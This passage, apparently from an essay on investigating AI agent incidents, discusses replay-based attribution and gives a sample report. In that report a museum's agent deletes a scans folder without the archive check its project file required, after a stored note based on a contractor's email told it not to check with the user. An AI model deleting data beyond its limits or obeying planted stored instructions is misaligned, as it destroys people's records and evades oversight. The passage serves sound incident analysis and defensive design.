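Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's action on something in its history should support the claim by replaying that case or by using a method that others have checked against replays. They would treat claims without this support as unverified, and they want reports to state how closely the restored system matched the original. Operators can't always meet this standard, particularly after the provider has withdrawn the model, but they can say which claims they have tested.

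Suppose the museum had been unable to run its replay. Its report might read:

> The agent deleted `scans-2019` at 15:42, in a session that Ana started. It got the path from a disk listing at 15:31. Three people read Ana's request, and two thought it could cover the folder. A stored note, based on a contractor's email, contained an instruction not to check with Ana about old scans. The agent did not check the archive, although the project file required it. The evidence does not show whether the agent would have deleted the folder without the note, and nobody has tested this because the provider has withdrawn the model. The log lacks the full text of two tool results, which could have contained other instructions.

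This report separates the established events from the note's influence, which hasn't been tested, and identifies the missing evidence. It doesn't label the cause "user error" just because Ana sent the last message, or "injection" just because an outsider wrote the email. If the museum had run the replay, the report would also need to give the number of runs with and without the note, the model version, and how the simulated tools responded to calls that weren't in the log.

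The museum can make some repairs without knowing which instruction led to the deletion. It can delete the note, make the harness enforce the archive check, and require Ana's approval before the agent removes any scans.
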